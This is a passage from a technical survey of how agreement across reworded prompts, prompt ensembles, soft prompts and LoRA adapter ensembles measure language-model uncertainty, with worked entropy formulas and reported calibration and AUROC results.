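The problem with treating prompts as an ensemble is that a set of paraphrases depends on whoever wrote them, whereas a posterior over weights depends on the training data. If a developer replaces five varied paraphrases with five nearly identical ones, the disagreement term shrinks even though the model has learned nothing. Cox and colleagues assume in their derivation that every wording is equally likely. In practice, a program that rewrites questions produces some phrasings more often than others, and this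 affects the measured disagreement.

Ross and colleagues meet this objection by approximating a real posterior over prompts. They write a description of a good prompt, have a language model propose revisions to a prompt, and randomly accept or reject each revision. The probability of acceptance depends on how well the revised prompt fits the description and how well the system answers a small set of labelled questions with it. After many rounds, the accepted prompts approximate a sample from the posterior. On QASPER, the method had an expected calibration error of 17.7%, compared with 28.5% for paraphrasing the question and 26.2% for resampling one prompt. It had the highest accuracy on all three datasets.

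Still, this posterior describes uncertainty about which instructions work best. With enough labelled questions, it would settle on the best prompt or a few equally good ones, and much of the disagreement could vanish even if the model had learned nothing more about Australia. The later conference version of *Textual Bayes* changed "uncertainty" in its title to "prompt uncertainty", which is more accurate.

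The more basic objection is that all the prompts go to one model, with one training history and one set of gaps in its knowledge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about whether the model's parameters are right for a given input. Under that definition, variation within one model cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, so the paper's method compares the model with others.

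The entropy formula can make this exact. Suppose a system varies both the prompt θ and the weights w. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total entropy into three terms:

H(Y | q) = average over θ and w of H(Y | q, θ, w) + I(Y; θ | q, w) + I(Y; w | q).

The middle term is the disagreement between prompts to the same model, averaged over models. The last term is the disagreement that remains between models after averaging each one over its prompts. Prompting a single model can estimate that model's contribution to the middle term, but not the last term. In the third row of the table, one model gives Sydney 99% under every prompt. If we add a second model that gives Canberra 99% under every prompt, the total becomes 1 bit. Entropy within each prompt and model contributes 0.08 bits, disagreement between models contributes 0.92, and disagreement between prompts contributes nothing.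 If both models gave Sydney 99% under every prompt, the last term would be zero too, so an ensemble of models can also miss the error.

Nemani and colleagues have some data on whether the prompt term behaves like a measure of ignorance. They fitted a Bayesian Prompt Ensemble to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and then checked whether the prompts disagreed more on other kinds of text. Here the AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar text produces more disagreement than an Amazon review, so it concerns unfamiliarity and not error. It was 89% for YouTube comments and 47% for sentences from film reviews. The low figure may be no failure, since judging film reviews is nearly the same task and the model is about as accurate on it. But the average entropy within each prompt did almost as well on the YouTube comments, at 85%. Most of what disagreement revealed about them was already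 visible in the uncertainty under single prompts. (The figures for questions from Yahoo were higher, at 92% and 90%, but those questions have ten possible labels instead of two, which leaves room for more entropy of every kind.)

"Prompt sensitivity" is a safer name for the term than "epistemic uncertainty". High sensitivity can be a symptom of ignorance, as Cox and colleagues argue, but low sensitivity is much weaker evidence of knowledge. If the term is called "epistemic uncertainty", a developer may take a low value to mean that the model knows the answer, and so trust the answers in the third row.

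### Soft prompts and low-rank adapters

Some methods train a small number of new parameters and leave the model's existing ones unchanged, which puts them between rewording a prompt and retraining the model. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put extra embeddings, called a soft prompt, before the question's own and trained only those. The extra embeddings need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt five tokens long adds 20,480 parameters to T5-XXL, which has 11 billion.

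Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, all on one frozen copy of T5-XXL, and combined their answers by vote. The average score was 90.5 for a single prompt, 91.0 for the best one and 91.3 for the vote. Five tuned copies of the model would take 42 gibibytes each, while the five prompts take almost no space and can run together in one batch. The gain is modest, and it is in accuracy, not in detecting errors.

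Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested abstention in *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*. Following the method for deep ensembles, they tuned a soft prompt several times from different random starts, using RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class. They measured selective risk averaged over all levels of abstention, where lower is better. Across seven text-classification datasets, this averaged 0.217 for the ensemble and 0.235 for a single tuned prompt, with 0.154 as the lowest possible value, and the ensemble did better on every dataset. Some of that improvement must come from higher accuracy (74.4% on average, compared with 72.9%), since a system with fewer errors has a lower risk at any coverage. Calibration improved on four of the datasets and got worse on the other three.

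These results don't transfer directly to paraphrases. Each soft prompt comes from a separate training run, and when 16 examples per class don't fully determine the task, different runs can reach different solutions. Paraphrases of a question aren't trained, so they differ only in wording.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the network's weights. Lester and colleagues distinguish adapters, which modify the function that processes the input, from soft prompts, which leave that function fixed and add to what it processes. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained several adapters for one language model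 and found that this consistently improved its accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

Ensemble members that share most of their weights can still be diverse, although those in BatchEnsemble were near-copies of one another. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that its members reached diverse solutions and together predicted as well as or better than an ensemble of complete, separately trained networks. The LoRA ensemble was also better calibrated, but diversity doesn't fully explain this, because in most of the experiments a single network with one adapter was already better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 complete networks.

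Disagreement within an ensemble of adapters is closer to epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense than disagreement across prompts, because the adapters are different sets of weights that all fit the data. But they differ only in what they learned during fine-tuning. If the original training data left out a fact or got it wrong, all the adapters start with the same gap or error.

### Comparisons on one base model

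Taparia and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, testing five paraphrases against five adapters on the same base models. A separate language model wrote the paraphrases. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned the adapters on the training questions, using different random seeds. Each paraphrase and each adapter produced one answer at temperature zero, and the uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of each set of five answers. The datasets were TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

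| Dataset | Model | Five paraphrases | Five adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 76.1% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 50.0% |

On factual questions the paraphrases do much better than the adapters, but the adapters' AUROCs are suspiciously close to 50%, which is what a score that is the same for every question would get. One explanation is that the five adapters agreed with each other on nearly every question. That would fit the earlier finding that fine-tuned versions of one model can agree too much when their training is too similar. If so, the paraphrases beat an ensemble with almost no variety, which is easy to do.

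The GSM8K figures are harder to trust because Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. Two arithmetic solutions can share nearly all their words and still differ in the final number. Gemma's paraphrase score is well below chance, which could mean that the model was more consistent when it was wrong, but mislabelled answers could produce the same pattern.

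In a comparison by Nemani and colleagues, sampling a model's weights worked better than varying its prompt. They tested Mistral 7B on four text-classification datasets, using either a Bayesian Prompt Ensemble of about 10 to 20 prompts or Laplace-LoRA, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained adapter and draws new sets of weights from it. Laplace-LoRA was more accurate and better calibrated on all four datasets. The accuracy gap was small on Amazon reviews (97.3% to 95.9%) but larger on Yahoo questions (71.7% to 59.3%), where the expected calibration error was 0.022 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.194 for the prompt ensemble.

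That comparison was far from equal. Nemani and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights, a deliberately cautious number, and their adapter had learned the task from labelled examples, while the prompted model had not. Fine-tuning alone could account for much of the difference. They did not set out to compare the two methods and did not investigate why the results differed. They also report no AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, which an abstention rule has to do.

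No published study seems to compare several prompts to one language model with an equal number of separately pretrained copies of that model. Such a study need not be expensive, because Kim and colleagues have already trained ensembles of models with 300 million parameters. Putting five wordings of each question to five such models would give 25 distributions per question. A researcher could use these to compute all three terms of the longer entropy formula and to count the errors that persist through every rewording but disappear when the model changes. Models that small know few facts, so the count might not carry over to the largest ones.

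## How is agreement across prompts measured?

A system that measures prompt agreement must produce several variants of a prompt, send them to the model, decide which answers match, and turn the matches into one number. Suppose it asks "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" in six wordings. Four of the answers are "Campbell-Bannerman", one is "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" and one is "Asquith". The first five are right, because Campbell-Bannerman succeeded Balfour in 1905 and Asquith followed in 1908. On a scale from 0 to 1, common scores for these six answers range from 0.21 to 0.83, depending on how the system matches them and which formula it uses.

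### Producing the variants

A developer could vary the Balfour question in any of these ways.

| Kind of variant | Example | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written template | Put "Reply with a name only" before the question | Leaves the question's own wording unchanged |
| System message | Change "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a friendly assistant" | Also leaves the question unchanged |
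| Dummy tokens | Add a line break or extra question marks | Changes very little |
| Shuffled options | Move Asquith from option A to option C | Works only for multiple choice |
| Synonym swap | "Who was the British premier after Arthur Balfour?" | Near-synonyms can differ in meaning |
| Model-written paraphrase | "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister?" | The rewriting model may change the question |
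| Expansion | "When Balfour resigned in 1905, who formed the next British government?" | Can add clues or mistakes |

Hand-written templates are the easiest to control, because the developer writes and reviews them once, then reuses them for every question. System messages, the standing instructions that come before a user's text, work the same way. When the answer options are shuffled, the system has to compare the content of the chosen options instead of their letters, because a model that picks "B" in every order has given a different answer each time.

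*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared system messages, dummy tokens and paraphrases. Paraphrases gave the lowest calibration error in more than half of the tests, perhaps because they change much more of the text. A single call to ChatGPT produced all the paraphrases of each question.

There are also many ways to paraphrase. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tried four rules of increasing strength: swap words for synonyms, change the sentence structure, rebuild the whole question, or expand it with more detail. Synonym swaps and expansion worked best on average. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) varied questions about a long passage. They translated the passage into French and back, because a language model left parts out when asked to paraphrase it. They also reordered sentences,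 repeated a sentence containing a name, and removed common words such as "the".

Measuring agreement this way assumes that the right answer stays the same across prompts, an assumption that can easily fail. One of Yang and colleagues' test questions asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The right option is saliva, and two of the wrong ones begin with "enzymes". When Mistral 7B expanded the question, it added the phrase "through enzyme secretion", which points towards those wrong options. The model was given the question without the options, so it could not check whether the added phrase favored any of them.

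A developer can check for such changes in several ways:

- Read a sample of the variants. This is slow but catches the most.
- Measure how similar each variant is to the original and discard those below a cut-off. This removes nonsense, but "before Arthur Balfour" is very similar to "after Arthur Balfour" and has a different answer.
- Ask a separate language model whether the two questions must have the same answer.
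- Compare accuracy on the original questions and on the variants, using questions with known answers. A large drop suggests that the rewriting is damaging the questions.

The last check would have revealed a problem in Yang and colleagues' tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral 7B was right 74% of the time with the original wording and 60% of the time when the system took the most common answer across ten expanded versions of the question. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning.

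*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 ways of altering the input to test whether preserving its meaning helps, using models that take video, audio and 3D point clouds as well as text. Changes that kept the meaning, such as playing a video at a different speed or adjusting the volume of a recording, were better on average for detecting wrong answers than changes that altered it, such as cropping a picture. Cropping made the models look too uncertain. This makes sense because a crop can remove the object the question is about, and a different answer may then be correct. The comparison did not include changes to text, but the same reasoning applies to a paraphrase that drops a condition from a question.

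### Querying the model

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Gao and colleagues found that calibration improved little after about five. Zhang and colleagues also got their best results with five, although the differences were small. On one set of video questions, the AUROC was 50.6% with two variants, 55.4% with five and 54.9% with ten. But with only five answers, the share that match the most common one can take only five values, so many questions tie and a threshold can't separate them.

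Unless the temperature is zero, the system also needs several answers to each prompt to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

Asking for reasoning before the answer can also improve the calibration of agreement scores. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, found that it did so for seven of eight models. They measured agreement by resampling one prompt, but the technique could also be used across different prompts.

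The system must also choose which answer to release. Yang and colleagues released the most common answer across the rewordings, while Gao and colleagues released the answer to the original prompt and used the rewordings only to score it. If the original wording of the Balfour question had produced "Asquith", the first approach would release "Campbell-Bannerman" with a score of 5/6. The second would give "Asquith" a score of zero, because none of the other five answers match it. When the original answer is always kept, a bad paraphrase can lower the score of a right answer but can't replace it with a wrong one. The drawback is that the rewordings can't correct an original answer that is wrong.

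### Deciding which answers match

Exact match compares the text of two answers, usually after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. It works well for option letters, numbers and yes/no answers. For names and sentences it overstates disagreement, for example by counting "Campbell-Bannerman" and "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" as different answers.

Semantic entropy groups answers by mutual entailment, which means that two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. A separate classifier usually judges this by estimating the probabilities that one text entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Each text has to include the question as well as the answer. "Campbell-Bannerman" alone doesn't imply "Henry Campbell-Bannerman", since other people have had that surname, but "The Prime Minister after Balfour was Campbell-Bannerman" can refer only to Henry.

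Similarity scores give each pair of answers a number instead of a yes/no decision. One kind compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the answers' meanings. A model such as Sentence-BERT produces an embedding for each answer, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Another kind counts shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, then combines its share of each answer into one score. If "Campbell-Bannerman" counts as two words, it shares both with "Henry Campbell-Bannerman". That is all of the first answer and two thirds of the second, for a score of 0.8.

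Similarity is useful for long answers that overlap only partly, but Wang and Zhang warn that similar responses may still differ in crucial details. For example, "The next Prime Minister was Asquith" and "The next Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman" differ only in the name, the one word that matters. Even the names alone, "Herbert Henry Asquith" and "Henry Campbell-Bannerman", get a ROUGE-L score of 0.33 because both contain "Henry".

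Gao and colleagues found that ROUGE-L consistently gave better calibration than Sentence-BERT embeddings or a related measure, BERTScore. Part of that advantage may come from how they graded the answers. On the datasets with free-text answers, they measured correctness by counting words shared with a reference answer, which favored a confidence score that also counts shared words.

### From matches to a score

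Lyu and colleagues compared three formulas. Suppose n answers fall into m groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, p₁ is the largest share, and p₂ is the second largest.

- The majority share is p₁.
- The entropy over answer groups is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the same formula as in semantic entropy.
- The gap is p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two most common answers.

After matching by meaning, the six answers to the Balfour question form groups of five and one. The majority share is 5/6, or 0.83, and the gap is 4/6, or 0.67. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, the entropy is

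H = −(5/6) ln(5/6) − (1/6) ln(1/6) = 0.152 + 0.299 = 0.45 nats.

Exact match puts the answer that includes a first name in its own group, so the groups have four, one and one answers. This makes the model look much less certain. The majority share drops to 4/6, or 0.67, the gap drops to 0.50 and the entropy rises to 0.87 nats.

The formulas can also rank the same answers differently, as these possible splits of six answers show.

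| Split | Majority share | Entropy (nats) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5–1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 4–1–1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 3–3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3–1–1–1 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.33 |

The majority share is the same for the last two splits. The 3–3 split is the more confident one by entropy, because the model gave only two answers, but the less confident one by the gap, because neither answer leads. The gap's ordering seems more sensible for abstention, since a system that releases one of two tied answers can expect to be wrong at least half the time if the shares reflect each answer's chance of being correct. Entropy even ranks the 3–3 split as more confident than 4–1–1, where one answer has a clear majority.

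Lyu and colleagues turn entropy, H, into a confidence between 0 and 1 using 1 − H / log m, where m is the number of different answers. This gives 0.35 for the Balfour answers when they are matched by meaning and 0.21 when they are matched exactly. Oddly, a 3–3 split scores zero, while a 2–1–1–1–1 split, which is close to complete disagreement, scores 0.03. Dividing by log n instead, where n is the total number of answers, gives 0.61 for the 3–3 split and 0.13 for the 2–1–1–1–1 split. Zhang and colleagues also divide by the largest entropy possible for their number of answers.

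Lyu and colleagues drew 40 answers per question on nine reasoning datasets and compared the formulas by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. For GPT-4, the three formulas scored almost the same, with 0.114 for the gap, 0.116 for entropy and 0.119 for the majority share. For Llama 70B, the majority share was best at 0.154, with the gap at 0.165 and entropy at 0.182. They recommend the gap as a default because it had the best or close to the best score for most models.

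Those results are weak evidence about abstention across prompts, because the answers came from resampling one prompt and the Brier score penalises confidence scores that are too low even if they rank the answers well. If the released answer to the Balfour question is right, the majority share of 0.83 gives a squared error of 0.03, and the entropy confidence of 0.35 gives 0.42.

### Averaging over templates

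When a model's probabilities are available, a system can average them over the prompts instead of counting answers. CAPE (Calibration via Augmented Prompt Ensembles), the 2023 method of Jiang and colleagues that treats prompts as a cheap ensemble, has three steps:

1. Reword the template or shuffle the answer options.
2. Run all the variants through the model in one batch.
3. Combine the resulting predictions.

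It requires no training, and it substantially improved the calibration of models tuned to follow instructions.

Hua, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, reworded each question and averaged each option's probability across the rewordings. On 900 multiple-choice questions, this lowered the expected calibration error of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 0.141 to 0.116. Temperature scaling alone, which divides the model's scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme, lowered the error to 0.090, and combining the two methods lowered it to 0.039. Accuracy fell slightly, from 64% to 62%. Much of the benefit of averaging therefore seems to come from moderating extreme probabilities, which temperature scaling also does, but the combined result suggests that the rewordings help in some other way too.

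Both methods give every prompt equal weight. Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, learn the weights from a small set of labelled examples:

1. Write several task instructions with the same meaning.
2. Run the labelled examples through the model with each instruction.
3. Estimate a weight for each instruction by variational inference, a method for approximating a Bayesian posterior.
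4. For a new input, average the model's output probabilities using these weights.

The weights can be interpreted using Bayes' rule. Suppose two instructions are initially equally plausible, and there are three labelled examples. The model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 with the first instruction and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 with the second. The products are 0.648 and 0.210, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.76 and 0.24. Instructions that the model handles badly therefore have less influence on the confidence score. Tonolini and colleagues found that weighting instructions gave significantly better calibration than several other methods on a range of text-classification tasks.

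One set of prompt weights may not suit every input. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) extended the method to models that judge which of two generated images is better, a task on which standard prompt ensembles did not work well. It groups the images into clusters and lets the weights depend on the cluster, which improved accuracy and calibration.

### Recovering a hidden probability

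Yang and colleagues offer an argument for why counting answers should work when the provider hides the model's probabilities. They assume that the model answers at a temperature of zero and that only two options, A and B, are plausible. Let d be the model's score for A minus its score for B. By the softmax function, the model's probability for A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), but the user sees neither d nor the probability. The argument runs as follows:

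1. The model answers A whenever d is above zero, whether the lead is large or tiny.
2. A rewording slightly changes the model's internal representation of the question, which shifts the difference from d to d + ε.
3. The model still answers A if ε is greater than −d.
4. If ε follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the chance of this is exactly 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

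The share of rewordings that produce A is then an estimate of the hidden probability. For example, if d is 1.1, the hidden probability is 75%, so a quarter of the rewordings would produce B even though repeating the original prompt would produce A every time.

The share of rewordings that produce A depends on how strongly they shift the model. If the typical shift is half as large, 90% of them produce A, and if it is twice as large, 63% do. Yang and colleagues plotted the shifts for one model and dataset and found a roughly logistic curve, but they acknowledge that the size of the shifts is generally unknown. Misjudging the size by the same amount for every question would harm calibration but not change the ranking. If some questions are more sensitive to rewording than others, the ranking suffers too.

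Even if every assumption holds, the method recovers only the model's own probability, which can be high for a wrong answer.

The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, three multiple-choice datasets and ten rewordings per question. The main reported gains in AUROC, of 10 to 40 percentage points, are over a baseline that assigns 100% confidence to every answer, which always gives an AUROC of 50%. The models' actual probabilities are a more informative baseline, and the best kind of rewording gave a higher AUROC than they did in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 84.7% with rewording and 74.1% with the probabilities.

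The argument above can't explain that result, because an estimate of the hidden probability should not outperform the probability itself. The two AUROCs may differ because they were computed on different answers. Rewording made the model wrong more often, and these errors may be easy to detect when the rewording damaged the question, because the answers scatter. The models' own probabilities had the better Brier score, which also penalises the extra errors, in seven of the nine cases. A system could avoid some of these errors by returning the answer to the original prompt, as Gao and colleagues do.

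### Weighting by similarity

SPUQ, Gao and colleagues' method, stands for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification". It reduces the influence of rewordings that stray too far from the original:

1. Produce k variants x₁ to xₖ of the original prompt x₀, and optionally change the temperature.
2. Get one answer to each prompt, y₀ to yₖ.
3. Measure the similarity s(x₀, xᵢ) between the original prompt and each variant, and the similarity s(y₀, yᵢ) between the original answer and each variant's answer.
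4. Compute the confidence in the original answer as

c = Σ s(x₀, xᵢ) s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ).

In the Balfour example, suppose the original wording and four of the five variants produce "Campbell-Bannerman". With equal weights, the confidence is 4/5, or 0.80. If each variant is instead weighted by its similarity to the original, with 0.5 for the variant that produced "Asquith" and 0.9 for each of the others, the confidence rises to 3.6/4.1, or 0.88.

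Gao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of paraphrasing the prompt with the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so resampling would mostly have repeated the error. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes", and SPUQ's confidence was 0.50.

Across five models, including GPT-4, and four question-answering datasets, SPUQ lowered the expected calibration error by about half on average. Rewording accounts for only part of this reduction, because raising the temperature also lowered the error, and the researchers used 30 questions with known answers to choose the kind of variant, the temperature and the similarity measure. They reported the correlation between confidence and accuracy but no AUROC.

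Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, use the similarities among all the prompts and all the answers, instead of comparing everything with the original. Their reasoning is that very different prompts can lead to the same answer, so they look at the spread of questions that could have led to each answer. The steps are:

1. Produce nine variants, for ten questions in all, and get several answers to each. Pick one answer per question.
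2. Compute the similarity between every pair of questions and divide each row of the resulting table by its sum. Row i then gives the probabilities of a random step from question i to each question, with similar questions more likely. Call this matrix Pₓ.
3. Do the same for the answers to get P_y.
4. Multiply P_y by Pₓ. The entry in row j and column i is the probability of starting at answer j, stepping to a similar answer, and then stepping from that answer's question to question i. Song and colleagues read it as the probability of question i given answer j.
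5. Take the ten diagonal entries pᵢ, which pair each question with its own answer, and compute −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A higher value means more uncertainty.
6. Repeat with other picks of the answers and average the results.

Suppose any two different questions have a similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, each pᵢ is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, each pᵢ is 0.122 and the score is 2.57. With more faithful paraphrases, at a similarity of 0.95, the scores in these two cases are 2.30 and 2.36. If the similarity is 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are, so the method can detect disagreement among the answers only when the questions vary somewhat.

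That may help explain why Song and colleagues got a higher AUROC on three datasets with question variants from a genetic algorithm than with paraphrases from ChatGPT. The algorithm replaces key words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes some, and recombines pieces of the results into new questions, which drift further from the original than the paraphrases do. This finding seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' advice to preserve the meaning, but Zhang and colleagues count all the answers equally, so a changed question adds false disagreement. Song and colleagues' method, Inv-Entropy, takes the differences between questions into account.

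With ChatGPT's paraphrases and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC of the methods tested on all five datasets, from 69.5% on GSM8K to 78.8% on TriviaQA. On four of the five, it led the best method from earlier work by one to six percentage points, and the figures have margins of about five points. The lead was larger on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where it scored 78.0% against 64.8%. With a single answer to each wording instead of repeated answers, its AUROC there was 60.4%. No method was best in every setting of Wang and Zhang's later benchmark.

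Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for changing the input at all. Let f* be the true function from inputs to answers and f̂ the model's approximation, both with numerical outputs. Small random steps of size σ in directions that leave f* unchanged play the role of paraphrases. For small steps,

variance of f̂ / σ² ≈ |∇f̂|² sin² θ,

where ∇f̂ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's output rises fastest, and θ is the angle between it and the gradient of f*. If the model responds to the same features of the input as the true function, θ is zero and paraphrases change nothing. If it also responds to irrelevant features, such as the choice of words, its output varies. But a model whose output is too high by the same amount everywhere has exactly the right gradient. The variance is then zero although every answer is wrong.

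### Training a classifier on agreement

Every formula so far fixes in advance how much each kind of disagreement counts. Pedapati and colleagues let labelled data decide:

1. Alter the prompt in four ways, by back-translation, reordering sentences, repeating a sentence and removing common words. Also resample the unchanged prompt. Collect five answers for each of these five strategies.
2. For each strategy, count the groups of answers that entail one another, and compute the average ROUGE score between answers.
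3. If an answer is long enough, split it into two parts and measure whether they contradict each other.
4. Train a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of these features and converts it to a probability, on 1,000 questions with known answers. Its output is the confidence score.

On question answering, the classifier had a higher AUROC than all seven competing methods for each of four models on each of four datasets. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, its lead over the next best method was small (96% to 94%). The lead was larger for Mistral 7B on SQuAD (84% to 70%), a dataset of questions about a given passage. Results on summarisation were mixed.

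The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 1,000 labelled questions and the competing scores did not. It also needs more calls to the model, though Pedapati and colleagues report that it did well with fewer training examples and with the same number of calls as the other methods. They counted an answer as right if its ROUGE score against the reference was above 0.3. The classifier's features also include ROUGE scores between answers, so this evaluation may have the same word-counting problem as SPUQ's.

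The learned weights show which kinds of disagreement are informative. Variation under plain resampling was useful in many cases. Sensitivity to sentence order was the best feature on SQuAD, while paraphrasing mattered more on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which have no accompanying passage. The useful features were similar across models, and a classifier trained on one model often worked on another. One trained on GPT-4's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 85% on Llama 2's answers, compared with 88% for one trained on Llama 2 itself. Pedapati and colleagues did not test transfer between datasets, which they expect to be harder. To use such a classifier on a new kind of question, a developer would probably need new labelled examples, though not necessarily from the same model.

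## Does prompt agreement predict correctness better than repeating one prompt?

Resampling one prompt is the obvious baseline for prompt agreement because it takes about as many calls and needs no extra prompts. When researchers held everything else fixed, agreement across reworded prompts predicted correctness better than agreement across resamples on factual questions, at least for older chat models. Comparisons of complete methods on newer models have mixed results, and in some of them the model's stated confidence predicts correctness better than either kind of agreement.

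### What rewording adds

On average, answers to two wordings agree less often than repeated answers to one. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 90% of the time to one wording and 50% of the time to another, and otherwise answers "Sydney". Two answers to the first wording match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two answers to the second match with probability 0.50, for an average of 0.66. One answer to each wording matches with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. In general, if pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings, rewording changes the expected agreement by

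Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

This is −0.16 in the example, and it can never be positive.

*JudgeSense* (2026) measured the drop for language models that judge other texts, testing 19 to 24 models on each of four tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement fell by 0.18 when the models judged coherence and by 0.03 to 0.06 when they judged factuality, relevance or preference. All four drops were statistically significant, but the paper warns against overinterpreting this. Any difference between the two distributions lowers the expected agreement, so a large enough study will nearly always detect a drop.

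For abstention, the extra disagreement helps only if it falls mainly on wrong answers. With two answers per question, the AUROC has a simple form. If the answers match on a share a of the questions that the model gets right and a share b of those it gets wrong, then

AUROC = ½ + ½(a − b).

Suppose that with resampling a is 90% and b is 60%, so the AUROC is 65%. If rewording lowers both shares by ten points, the AUROC doesn't change. If it lowers a to 85% and b to 45%, the AUROC rises to 70%. Determining whether rewording is worthwhile therefore requires questions with known answers, not just a measure of how sensitive the model is to wording.

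### The same number of answers, more wordings

Portillo Wightman and colleagues tested prompt agreement on ten multiple-choice datasets with the models T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. They started with prompts written by people and then had a language model write more, because a score based on more prompts can be more fine-grained. Prompt agreement was better calibrated than their baseline, the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. But the baseline uses only one answer, so the improvement could come from the different wordings or just from having several answers, which repeating one prompt would also provide.

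Calibration is also a poor basis for comparing methods that abstain. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) measures agreement across five templates and notes that a voting rule has zero calibration error by design on any question it rejects for lack of agreement.

Cox and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by fixing the total number of answers per question at six or twelve and varying only how many paraphrases those answers were spread over. They used the first 1,000 questions from the validation sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions and repeated each experiment five times. They call their results "calibration", but the figures are AUROCs.

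The table shows results for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. It uses the eigenvalue score, which treats the answers as points in a network, linked by how strongly they imply one another. If the answers fall into completely separate groups, the score equals the number of groups, and partial overlaps give values in between.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
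| 1 × 6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| 2 × 3 | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| 3 × 2 | 84.2% | 69.0% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| 1 × 12 | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 × 6 | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| 3 × 4 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| 4 × 3 | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 85.6% | 70.9% |

Using one answer to each of six paraphrases, rather than six answers to one, raised the AUROC by 5.5 percentage points on TriviaQA and 3.2 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, adding a second paraphrase provided about three quarters of the gain. Six answers to six paraphrases also did better than twelve answers to one on both datasets.

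A standard result about sampling helps explain this. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often the model gives a certain answer, averaged over all wordings. Let B be the variance of that probability between wordings, and W the average variance of a single answer within a wording. With n wordings and m answers in total, the variance of the estimate is

B/n + W/m.

More answers reduce only the second term. If half of all wordings yield "Canberra" 90% of the time and the other half yield it 50% of the time, B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. The typical error of the estimate is then 26 percentage points with six answers to one wording, 23 points with twelve answers to one wording, and 19 points with one answer to each of six wordings. Repeating one wording can't reduce the error below 20 points, the square root of B. If B is zero, it doesn't matter how the answers are divided among wordings.

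The choice of score also mattered. On Natural Questions, rewording did not improve ordinary entropy, whose AUROC was 54.6% with one paraphrase and 54.3% with six. Semantic entropy rose from 60.2% to 62.0%. For the same six answers to six paraphrases, AUROC ranged from 54% to almost 70% depending on the score, a much larger difference than rewording made.

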